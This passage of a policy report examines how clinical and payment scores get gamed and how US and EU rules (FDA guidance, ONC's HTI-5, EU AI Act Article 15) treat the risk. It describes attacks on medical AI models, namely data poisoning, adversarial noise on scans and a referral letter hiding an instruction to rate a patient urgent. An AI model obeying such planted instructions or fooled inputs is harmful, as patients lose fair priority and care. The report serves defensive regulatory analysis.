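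This effect is hard to find in real refusals. Some of the patients who waited longer under the WISeR pilot may have been delayed because of other people's false claims. But doctors can also overuse a procedure without falsifying anything, so the delays can't all be attributed to gaming.

Honest hospitals can suffer directly when a payer's fraud checks make mistakes. The AI Incident Database lists four reports that an AI claims system at Kenya's public health insurer rejected hospitals' legitimate claims as fraudulent. A hospital in that position has to treat patients without knowing whether it will be paid.

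The effect on insurers is easier to measure, because Medicare applies the same 5.9% cut to every private plan's scores. In 2024, MedPAC estimates, 16% of members belonged to plans that coded too lightly to justify the cut, while eight insurers coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare. An insurer that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does therefore receives 5.9% too little for its members. One that codes 20% higher still receives about 13% too much:

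1.20 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.13

### The cost to the public

MedPAC estimates that higher payments to private plans will add about $11 billion in 2026 to premiums for Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' visits and outpatient care. That is roughly $175 per person for the year, or $14.61 a month.

The $175 covers every reason private plans cost Medicare more, not just coding. Coding accounts for $22 billion of the $76 billion in extra payments. If it accounts for the same share of the extra premiums, it costs each person about $51. Gaming costs less than that because some of the extra coding is honest.

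People in traditional Medicare pay the higher premium and get nothing for it. Members of private plans pay it too, but Medicare also gives their plans an average of $2,660 a year per member, mostly for extras such as lower fees and vision care. Many members may therefore gain more than they pay in higher premiums, at the expense of taxpayers and people in traditional Medicare.

### Who is able to game a score?

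Random errors spread harm much more evenly than gaming does. Suppose two hospitals have equally sick patients waiting for the same livers. If laboratory errors move each patient's score up or down by as much as 3 points, some livers go to the wrong patients, but each hospital still gets about half of the livers. If one hospital instead adds 3 points to all its patients' scores, it gets more than half, year after year, and the other hospital's patients wait longer.

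The hospitals best able to raise scores may be those with the most money. *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices in New York* (Dragan, Desai and colleagues, 2022) followed 359,311 Medicaid patients who had stayed in at least two hospitals between 2010 and 2014. It grouped the hospitals by the share of their patients with private insurance.

Patients who moved from the quarter of hospitals with the fewest privately insured patients to the quarter with the most received 1.37 more diagnoses on average than patients who moved between two hospitals in the lowest quarter. Those who moved from the highest quarter to the lowest received 1.67 fewer. Chronic illnesses tend to accumulate, so a change in the patients' health is unlikely to explain that drop. The differences were even larger for people with a stroke or heart attack, who seldom choose where they go, which suggests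 that the pattern isn't just the result of sicker patients choosing better-funded hospitals.

Private insurers pay hospitals more for the same diagnosis, so hospitals with many privately insured patients earn more from using coding software and trained coders. Dragan and colleagues think the longer diagnosis lists for Medicaid patients are a side effect of investing in this software and staff. The additional diagnoses also tended to be conditions that are easy to upcode, such as depression and nerve damage. Patients were no more likely to be diagnosed with conditions that are hard to upcode, such as multiple sclerosis or a fractured skull.

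The study didn't examine the software, and the extra diagnoses may be real ones that poorer hospitals lacked the staff to record. Either way, a score that counts diagnoses will make patients at better-funded hospitals look sicker. Black and Hispanic patients made up 64% of admissions at the hospitals with the fewest privately insured patients and 44% at those with the most, so such a score would more often understate how ill Black and Hispanic patients are.

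Recording more diagnoses can also improve a hospital's reputation. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 equally sick patients, and 50 die at each. If the second hospital records more diagnoses, a model might predict 50 deaths at the first and 60 at the second. The second would then appear to have 17% fewer deaths than expected, although its results are the same as the first's.

There is less evidence about which individual patients benefit. In the 1998 survey of American doctors, patients' requests were one influence on whether doctors manipulated insurers' rules. Patients who know what to ask for may therefore have an advantage.

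### How gamed records mislead later models

When a billing office adds a false diagnosis only to get paid, the code may stay in the data for years, and researchers may use it to train a model. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* calls this "billing pollution" and argues for using medication records alongside diagnosis codes.

Suppose 100 patients have a code for a serious disease. Eighty really have it, and 20% of them will die within a year. The other 20 have a false code and a 2% risk. A model that uses only the code gives all 100 the average risk, 16.4%, so it underestimates the risk for everyone who is truly ill. An alert that fires at 18% would miss all 80. A model that also uses laboratory results could partly separate the two groups. Unlike someone who deliberately poisons data, the billing office doesn't care what the model learns, but the people who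 rely on the model are still misinformed.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* warns that hospitals may edit codes while they dispute payment with an insurer. A model trained on the final codes can then learn from information that didn't exist when a doctor had to make the decision.

Some researchers already allow for upcoding in their results. *Long Term Outcomes and Effects of Surgery on Degenerative Spinal Deformity* used 14 years of national insurance claims from Taiwan. Its researchers suspected that hospitals had recorded a spinal deformity for some patients who had actually come in with nerve problems, so they recalculated the results 100,000 times, assuming that between 50% and 90% of the cases were upcoded. That range was a deliberately pessimistic assumption rather than a measurement, and the researchers note that Taiwan punishes fraudulent coding heavily.

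Family doctors' records have similar problems. *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records* found that coding incentives and differences between practices were linked to how often a diagnosis reappeared in a patient's record. It suggests using data from fewer organisations or a shorter period, which would make the records more consistent but leave researchers with fewer patients.

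### What incident reports record

American manufacturers and hospitals must report certain problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. Each report counts as a malfunction, an injury or a death. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports about devices that use machine learning. More than 98% of them concerned fewer than five devices, and none gave the location of the event.

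A gamed score doesn't fit these categories well. If a nurse enters a false breathing rate, the software correctly calculates a score from the wrong number, so nothing has malfunctioned. Babic and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients when only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong. The error is visible only across the whole group, but the database collects reports one event at a time. The database also doesn't track operator errors separately, so it is little help in finding deliberately false entries.

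Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 events in MAUDE, 82% of which involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed. Someone who games a score interferes at the same stage, but a report would identify this as gaming only if whoever filed it recorded that the interference was deliberate.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum publishes codes that help regulators in different countries sort reports by problem and cause. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, applied its 27 broad categories of device problem to 903 AI devices, of which only 77 had any report or safety notice. They name 20 of the categories, including output, software and usage, and none of those 20 is manipulation. A narrower term, "computer system security problem",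 covers unauthorised access to software or data, according to CISMeF's *Computer system security problem*, an entry in a French catalogue of medical terms. That term would fit an intruder who changed a patient's data, but it doesn't clearly fit a billing clerk who did the same, because the clerk has permission to enter the data.

A guide from IMDRF (2026) gives the example of chest X-ray software that missed an elderly patient's pneumonia because its training data included too few similar patients. The codes record a false negative and a problem with the AI's training. An investigator who found that someone had poisoned the training data could choose the same codes, and a regulator could tell the difference only from the written description. Medicare's payment formula and insurers' coverage models aren't medical devices, so problems with them don't belong in these databases.

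Hospitals have their own systems for reporting threats to patients' safety, but staff may not use them for software problems. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss doctors, found that they preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors about problems with electronic records. It also cites an analysis of 12 years of incident reports in England and Wales, in which about two in every million reports involved failures of health software, too few to be a realistic count. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI called on health systems to report errors by clinical AI (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*).

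Public databases of AI incidents come closest to having a category for manipulation. The AI Incident Database uses a classification that separates intentional from unintentional harm. It has one category for attacks on AI systems, including manipulation that causes unsafe outputs, and another for using AI to commit fraud. Calculated noise added to a scan would fit the category for attacks. A patient who exaggerates pain to a triage model isn't exploiting a security flaw or using AI to deceive someone else, so neither category clearly applies.

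These databases also depend heavily on publicity. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on news articles and probably captures only some incidents. *Position* (2024), a paper proposing a common way to describe AI security incidents, says researchers, companies and regulators haven't agreed on what reports of these incidents should contain.

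*From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes that reports on healthcare AI include the model's inputs and output, what staff did next, and how often people use the product. An investigator could then compare the recorded inputs with the patient's real condition. To detect gaming, the investigator would also need the report to show who entered each value and whether anyone changed it later.

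Better forms would help only if someone noticed the gaming. An anonymous caller exposed the German liver fraud, the Chicago cases involved a whistleblower, and comparisons of payment data revealed Medicare's overpayments. In the IMDRF guide, "patient" includes any other person affected by an incident, so a hospital could in principle report harm to someone who lost a bed because of another patient's false score. But staff would first have to discover that the score was false, and the displaced patient's chart would show only that the ward was full.

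## What do United States regulators require?

Incident reports come after harm has occurred, but United States regulators can also ask for evidence before a hospital starts using a score. What they ask for depends on the score's purpose. The FDA oversees software that warns of sepsis or a stroke and expects its makers to test its security. It does not oversee many scores for less urgent risks, and scores that set payments or coverage aren't medical devices. Even for software the FDA oversees, its draft guidance on AI doesn't specify how much manipulation a score must withstand.

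### Which scores count as medical devices

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient, out of that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

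- It does not analyse medical images, the raw signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated readings from a monitor.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

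The skin-cancer classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked would fail this criterion because it reads an image. A program that takes a creatinine result from the chart would meet it, since the FDA counts a single test result as medical information. A blood pressure from a clinic visit is also medical information, while hourly pulse and oxygen readings form a pattern, and the agency accepts that there is a continuum between the two.

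Urgent scores fail the last condition because, the FDA reasons, a professional who must act at once won't have time to check how the software reached its answer. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary entries from the record. So is a program that decides whether a suspected stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre.

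The invented triage score has only two simple inputs, but it would probably count as a device too, because its alert calls a doctor to an emergency patient. A program that calculated NEWS and raised an alarm would be hard to distinguish from the FDA's examples, although a nurse who adds up the same score on a paper chart isn't using software.

The exemption covers only software for professionals, so an online symptom checker that advises patients meets the definition of a device. Under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products of this kind.

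Medicare's payment formula falls outside device law because it predicts a patient's costs rather than diagnosing illness. The 2016 law also excludes administrative software, including programs that process claims or determine eligibility for benefits. A tool that predicts how many days of nursing care an insurer should cover may affect a patient's recovery as much as a sepsis alert does, but whether it is legally a device depends on its intended use.

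The FDA does not check the accuracy of such a tool in advance, so its errors become public only if someone keeps records and releases them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports figures from released records on WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI in prior authorization. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, which raised the share to 84%.

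### More freedom for slower scores

Until January 2026, the FDA took a stricter view of risk scores. Its 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output rather than a recommendation, so software that produced one could not qualify for the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that Congress never wrote.

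The new guidance, which the FDA issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, drops that statement. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. The FDA's paired examples show where it stops:

| FDA does not plan to enforce device rules | FDA keeps its oversight |
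|---|---|
| Risk of a future heart attack or similar event, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk over the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near-real-time readings, to guide immediate care |
| Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care for acute back pain after an injury |

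FDA oversight depends on the data a score uses as well as on the deadline. If the developer of the heart score adds genetic data with no established relevance to the result, the FDA will oversee the score again.

Enforcement discretion gives developers less security than an exemption. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that, in the FDA's view, single-output products still fail the condition on recommendations. The agency has only chosen not to act, and it could reverse that decision.

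The new test is also vague. It is unclear what having "only one option" means for a score such as a 12% chance of a heart attack, which isn't a choice between treatments. The FDA gives examples instead of a definition, and some common scores fall between them. The agency would not oversee software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, but it does oversee software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings. A hospital's score for the risk of readmission within 30 days resembles both.

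The scores given this freedom are no harder to game than the others. The heart score includes smoking history, which a patient can misreport as easily as pain. The main protection is the professional, who has time to ask again. To help professionals, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, explain the method in plain language, and have the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. Such a warning would catch a weight of 700 kilograms but not a patient's false claim to have never smoked.

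It also assumes that the professional wants the right answer. If a doctor enters a false value to get a particular result, the FDA is still relying on that doctor to review it. The explanation of the method may even help her, because it shows which entries raise the score. This drawback of openness is probably small, since people who use a score every day can work out much of this for themselves.

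### Cybersecurity law for devices

Section 524B of the device law, which Congress added in 2022, sets binding security duties for makers of "cyber devices". These are broadly devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, so the section should cover most hospital alerts that count as devices. A maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, supply updates, and list the software components.

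The FDA published general guidance on device cybersecurity in 2023 and has since revised it. The guidance describes the evidence the agency wants to see before a device is sold. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that extends this advice to AI, lists the 2023 guidance's objectives as authenticity (including data integrity), authorization, availability, confidentiality, and timely updates.

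These objectives protect data from people who shouldn't be able to read or change it. Suppose a nurse logs in with her own password and records a breathing rate of 20 when the true rate is 21. She is authorized, the entry came from her, and it reaches the software unchanged, so every security control has worked even though the score is wrong.

### Seven threats, two tests

The FDA published the AI draft in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it as a priority for fiscal year 2027. Even the final version will only make recommendations, although the agency intends the security chapter to help makers of cyber devices meet their duties under section 524B.

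That chapter names seven risks that a cyberattack could create or worsen:

- data poisoning;
- model evasion, which covers any input that someone crafts or modifies to mislead the model;
- model inversion or stealing, in which someone uses forged data to copy the model or infer details from it;
- data leakage, in which someone gets at sensitive training or patient data;
- overfitting, in which someone deliberately fits the model too closely to certain data, so that it handles altered patient data badly;
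- model bias, in which someone manipulates training data or exploits a known bias;
- performance drift, in which someone slowly shifts the data so that the model becomes less accurate.

The FDA asks manufacturers to add any AI-specific risks to the threat model and security risk assessment they already prepare. Manufacturers should describe how they control access to data, encrypt it and remove patients' identities from it. They should also explain why their security tests suit the model's risks. The tests should include at least fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed input to see whether it crashes or misbehaves, and penetration testing, in which people try to break in.

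Both are standard tests for any networked software, and neither has to include an adversarial example. Software that handles malformed files well would still accept the mole photograph with calculated noise, because it is a valid image file. Testing the model on randomly altered photographs wouldn't reveal the weakness either, because random noise would have to shift z about 250 times as far as it usually does to raise the mole's risk to even 50%.

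The draft doesn't specify which attack a model should face, how much the attacker may change the input, or how much accuracy the model may lose. A pass mark would need all three. For example, it might require that a skin-cancer classifier stay at least 80% accurate when an attacker who has the weights can change every pixel value by 0.004. Without a pass mark, a penetration tester could still try a gradient attack if the manufacturer asked for one, and an FDA reviewer could still decide that two basic tests are too few for an image classifier.

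Without such a standard, two manufacturers could both describe their products as tested against evasion after running very different tests. One might use many steps of projected gradient descent with full access to the weights, while the other might try a single-step attack on a substitute model. The product that faced the weaker attack might well appear more robust.

The same draft is stricter about ordinary accuracy. For clinical studies, the FDA asks manufacturers to set criteria for success and failure before the study begins and to justify them clinically. It also asks for a large enough sample and for results for groups such as women and older patients. As with security, manufacturers choose the figure themselves, but the security chapter contains no request that they commit to one in advance.

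### Robustness has a price

The FDA suggests adversarial training (training a model partly on attacked examples) as a defence against both data poisoning and evasion. For poisoning, it also suggests authenticating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints of files). For evasion, it also suggests strict checks that each input fits the expected pattern.

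The FDA warns that adversarial training can make a model less accurate on normal cases, and it asks manufacturers to explain how they manage that trade-off. Suppose the training lowers a sepsis model's detection rate from 72% to 69%, but lowers the success rate of one kind of attack from 90% to 20%. Among 1,000 patients with sepsis, the hardened model misses 30 more than the original, whether or not anyone attacks it. If attacks are as rare as the incident databases suggest, a hospital might reasonably prefer the original model. The trade-off is a fair reason for the FDA not to set one pass mark for every product, but it doesn't explain why a manufacturer shouldn't have to publish its test results.

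The draft recommends that a device's public summary describe the type of model and its limits, the data used for development and testing, the statistical confidence of the predictions, and any plans for updates. A manufacturer could follow all of that advice without disclosing whether it had tried to fool the model. The security evidence goes into a separate part of the submission to the FDA, so a hospital that wants to see it may have to ask the vendor.

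### Labels for predictive tools

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has also been asking for information about many scores, including some that the FDA doesn't review. ONC runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to provide 31 facts about it, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and how its developer will monitor it. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label. Developers also had to analyse and manage each tool's risks, including those related to robustness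 and security.

ONC is now abolishing both requirements through a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. ONC originally proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its summary of the proposal. The final version removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still ends the model cards. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's review of the rule, so the old requirements remain in force for a few more weeks.

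Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to display the facts on each model card, review and update them, or show certifiers how they manage risk and watch for declining performance. The $1.55 billion is the government's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, so we can't tell from it how much the model cards cost.

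ONC gave three reasons for ending the cards: clinicians rarely opened them, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the change, and some replied that the cards had always been mainly for the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not for clinicians at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic agrees with ONC that few clinicians read the cards but finds this reply persuasive, because a hospital could use a card to compare a vendor's promises with later results.

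Such a comparison might help to expose gaming. Suppose a card lists 50% of a tool's alerts as correct, and a year after installation the hospital finds that only 35% are. Staff may have learned which entries set off the alert, or the hospital's patients may differ from those in the vendor's study. The hospital can't tell from the card which explanation is right, but without the card's figure it might not notice a problem at all.

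ONC's appeal to the FDA is weak for scores for which the FDA has just decided not to enforce its requirements. A heart-risk score inside a certified health record came under enforcement discretion in January and will no longer need a model card from December. The developer must still let clinicians check the basis of the score. The FDA recommends doing so by providing much of the same information as the card, including a description of the data and the validation results. But developers don't have to follow this recommendation, and the FDA doesn't review the product before hospitals start using it.

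Hospitals can still ask for the same facts when they buy software. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 into the purchase contract and requesting them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital.

### The nondiscrimination rule

The civil-rights rule that ONC referred to dates from 2024 and applies section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule does not cover the companies that write their software.

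The rule addresses bias, but gaming can bias a score that uses none of those inputs. At the New York hospitals that Dragan and colleagues studied, a score that counts diagnoses would tend to understate how ill Black and Hispanic patients are, even though race isn't one of its inputs. The rule's general ban on discrimination might still apply, but a hospital that searched only for tools that use race or sex would miss this score.

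### Intruders and authorized users

These rules deal mainly with outsiders who break in. The AI draft attributes all seven of its risks to "cyber threats" or "cyber attackers", and many of the protections it suggests keep outsiders away from the data. A billing office that gradually learns which codes to use can shift a model's data much as the draft's "performance drift" does, without having to attack anything.

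The draft's description of model evasion is broader than the examples, because it doesn't require an attacker to break in. A clinic that added calculated noise to its own patient's scan before a regulated device read it would fit the description, and checks on the input might catch it. But the duties fall on the manufacturer, so the FDA can ask the manufacturer to make the device harder to fool, but someone else has to deal with the clinic.

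| What happens | What federal law offers |
|---|---|
| An intruder corrupts the training data of a sepsis alert | Device security rules, and criminal law on hacking |
| A clinic adds invisible noise to a scan that an insurer's model reads | Fraud law; the insurer's model isn't a device |
| A Medicare plan submits a diagnosis that the chart doesn't support | The False Claims Act, if the plan acted knowingly |
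| A nurse records a lower breathing rate to avoid an alert | No rule on software; the hospital may discipline the nurse |
| A patient exaggerates pain to a triage model | Nothing in practice |

Fraud law deals with financial losses, so it covers some gaming of clinical scores only because the gaming also leads to improper payments. The government could pursue the Chicago transplant hospitals because it had paid for intensive care that patients didn't need. If the hospitals had raised the same patients' priority without billing for anything extra, prosecutors would have had a much harder case, although the patients who were overtaken would have been no better off.

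The FDA draft suggests that manufacturers monitor a device after sale for possible causes of worse performance, including "changes in users' behavior". Such monitoring could help to reveal gaming by authorized users. In the invented triage score, a patient with a heart rate of 90 sets off the alert by reporting a pain of 7. If the share of such patients reporting exactly 7 rose from 10% to 25% after the score came into use, the manufacturer would have good reason to suspect that people had learned the threshold. It would still have to rule out a change in who was coming to the hospital.

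However, the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most devices that need the agency's clearance go through this process. The agency can require a plan for a new type of device or as a condition of approving a high-risk one.

Hospital staff may not notice the problem. The FDA points out that when software predicts a future event, one professional may use the prediction and another may see the patient later. The doctor who finds that a patient was never in danger may therefore not know that a score had moved that patient ahead of others.

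## What do European law, international bodies and the medical profession ask for?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical scores, to deal with data poisoning and adversarial examples. In this respect, the European Union has gone further than the United States. But the requirement won't apply to any health score before December 2027, and the Act doesn't specify how much manipulation a score must withstand. International bodies and medical organisations mostly offer non-binding advice.

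### Accidents and attacks in Article 15

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout its life. It deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires it to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

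Paragraph 5 also lists weaknesses specific to AI that developers must address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which corrupts a ready-trained component that a developer builds into a model;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which it defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake";
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

Prompt injection isn't on the list by name, but a referral letter with a hidden instruction to rate the patient as urgent would fit the definition of an adversarial example.

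*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, concludes that both robustness and cybersecurity require a system to keep performing when something disrupts it. It also finds legal problems in the provisions. One difficulty is that Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of both but, like the FDA's draft, sets no pass mark. It does require the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

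European buyers should at least get more information than American buyers. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the developer tested it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. A hospital could then see whether the developer's tests included deliberate attacks.

### Does "unauthorised" include a nurse or a patient?

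Most people who game health scores are entitled to enter the data, so whether paragraph 5 covers them depends on what they need authorisation to do. If they need it only to use the system, a nurse with a login is authorised, and so is a patient whom the hospital has asked to rate their pain. If they need it to change the system's output, a clinic that is allowed to upload scans is still not authorised to add noise that misleads the model.

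The term "third parties" is also hard to apply. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. A hospital that deploys its own triage model is hard to describe as a third party. A clinic that sends scans to an insurer's model fits the term better, because the insurer is the deployer.

The Act's explanatory notes support the narrower reading, since they refer to "malicious third parties" and cyberattacks. A summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which has no legal force, also describes the measures as protection against cyberattacks. But the definition of an adversarial example depends on what the input is designed to do, and doesn't mention who sent it. No court has applied the paragraph to a high-risk system, because it isn't yet in force for those systems.

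Calculated noise from an authorised clinic is therefore a borderline case. A plain false entry is much less likely to count as an attack, because an attack must also exploit a vulnerability in the system. A patient who reports a pain of 8 instead of 4 hasn't exploited one, since the software calculates the correct score for an 8.

Other parts of the Act offer a better basis for dealing with false entries. Paragraph 4 covers errors that arise from interaction with people, whether deliberate or not. Article 9 requires developers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from a system's purpose but results from predictable human behaviour. After the German transplant scandal, the developer of an AI system for ranking transplant patients could hardly argue that false reports of dialysis were unforeseeable.

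Article 26 also requires deployers, such as hospitals, to make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A regulator might use this against a hospital whose staff routinely enter a breathing rate of 20 to avoid alerts, though "relevant" and "representative" don't mean "true". The Act places no such duty on patients, since people who use AI for personal purposes aren't deployers.

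### Which health uses are high-risk?

Under the EU's AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to check it. This includes most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. High-risk status doesn't change a product's class under device law, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) notes. Annex III of the Act separately lists sensitive uses of AI that are high-risk even if the software isn't a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the annex's current wording.

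| Use | Example | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices that a notified body must check | A sepsis alert; a skin-cancer classifier | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency calls, ambulance dispatch and emergency triage | A model that decides which caller gets an ambulance first | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' decisions on access to essential services, including healthcare | A model that decides who qualifies for publicly funded home care | 2 December 2027 |
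| Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | A model that predicts an applicant's costs and sets the premium | 2 December 2027 |

In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft treats AI systems that form part of a larger one as a single system, so the whole system is high-risk if one module has a use listed as high-risk. A vendor therefore couldn't limit its duties to the triage module of a larger AI product for emergency departments.

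Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption will seldom help the developer of a health score, because it doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and European data-protection law counts automated predictions about someone's health as profiling.

The list has gaps. Its insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims. A private insurer's model for refusing treatment, or a length-of-stay tool like nH Predict, would have to qualify in some other way, perhaps as a medical device or because the insurer makes decisions on behalf of a public authority.

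The Act may also not cover simple scores. It defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its explanatory notes exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. NEWS is a points table, so it probably falls outside that definition. MELD is harder to classify, because statisticians fitted its weights to patient data but a hospital's software only calculates a fixed formula. If MELD isn't AI, Article 15 doesn't apply to the kind of score German hospitals falsified.

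### Why the dates moved

The main duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for medical devices a year later. Shortly before the first deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the former by 16 months and the latter by 12. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities needed to enforce the rules.

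Some products belong to both groups, such as an emergency triage model that is also a medical device. The amendment requires their developers to follow the checks in device law, but its article on dates lists the two groups separately and doesn't state which date applies to a product in both. A cautious developer would prepare for December 2027.

Products already on sale get more time. A company that first sells a sepsis model in June 2028 could still sell new copies to private hospitals in 2035 without ever meeting Article 15, provided it hasn't significantly changed the design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Public hospitals will benefit from that deadline only if they count as public authorities.

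The European Union exempted products already lawfully on sale from the high-risk requirements so that companies would not have to recertify them. But hospital staff and patients will have years to learn how an unchanged model responds. The exemption may also discourage a company from redesigning a model that people have learned to fool, since a significantly changed model would have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

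### Could medical devices still leave the Act?

Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but most of them apply to products in Section B only if the EU writes them into the laws for those products. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into each sector's own law, which would have given device makers one set of rules. The Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both laws in parallel, and its position prevailed.

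The Commission can still reduce the overlap. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where developers can be excused from parts of the AI Act because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Article 15 is one of the provisions it may limit. It would have difficulty justifying a limit for adversarial examples, because the device law doesn't mention them and the amendment lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the AI-specific risks for which the Act adds to product law.

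A separate reform of device law could have a much larger effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 16 December 2025, would change Annex I of the AI Act as well as the device rules. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the proposal would move devices to Section B, so the high-risk requirements would apply to them only if the Commission later adopted an act applying them. According to another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would have to take those requirements into account when it wrote detailed rules for devices.

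Gleiss Lutz wrote in May 2026, after negotiators agreed on the AI amendment, that the move would therefore not happen. That was correct for the amendment, but the device reform is still pending. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expected that reform to be the main forum for settling how the two laws fit together. The Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

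Supporters of the move argue that two overlapping laws duplicate paperwork without making products safer. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposed an earlier attempt to make the same change through the AI amendment, argues that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations attached to it. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent checks, but the legal concern is sound. If the move goes ahead and the Commission adds nothing to device law, manufacturers will have no binding duty that mentions adversarial examples.

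### What device law requires in the meantime

The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, already sets some similar requirements. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security and testing, and protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. A notified body could therefore ask today how a skin-cancer classifier responds to altered images, but the regulation doesn't require it to do so.

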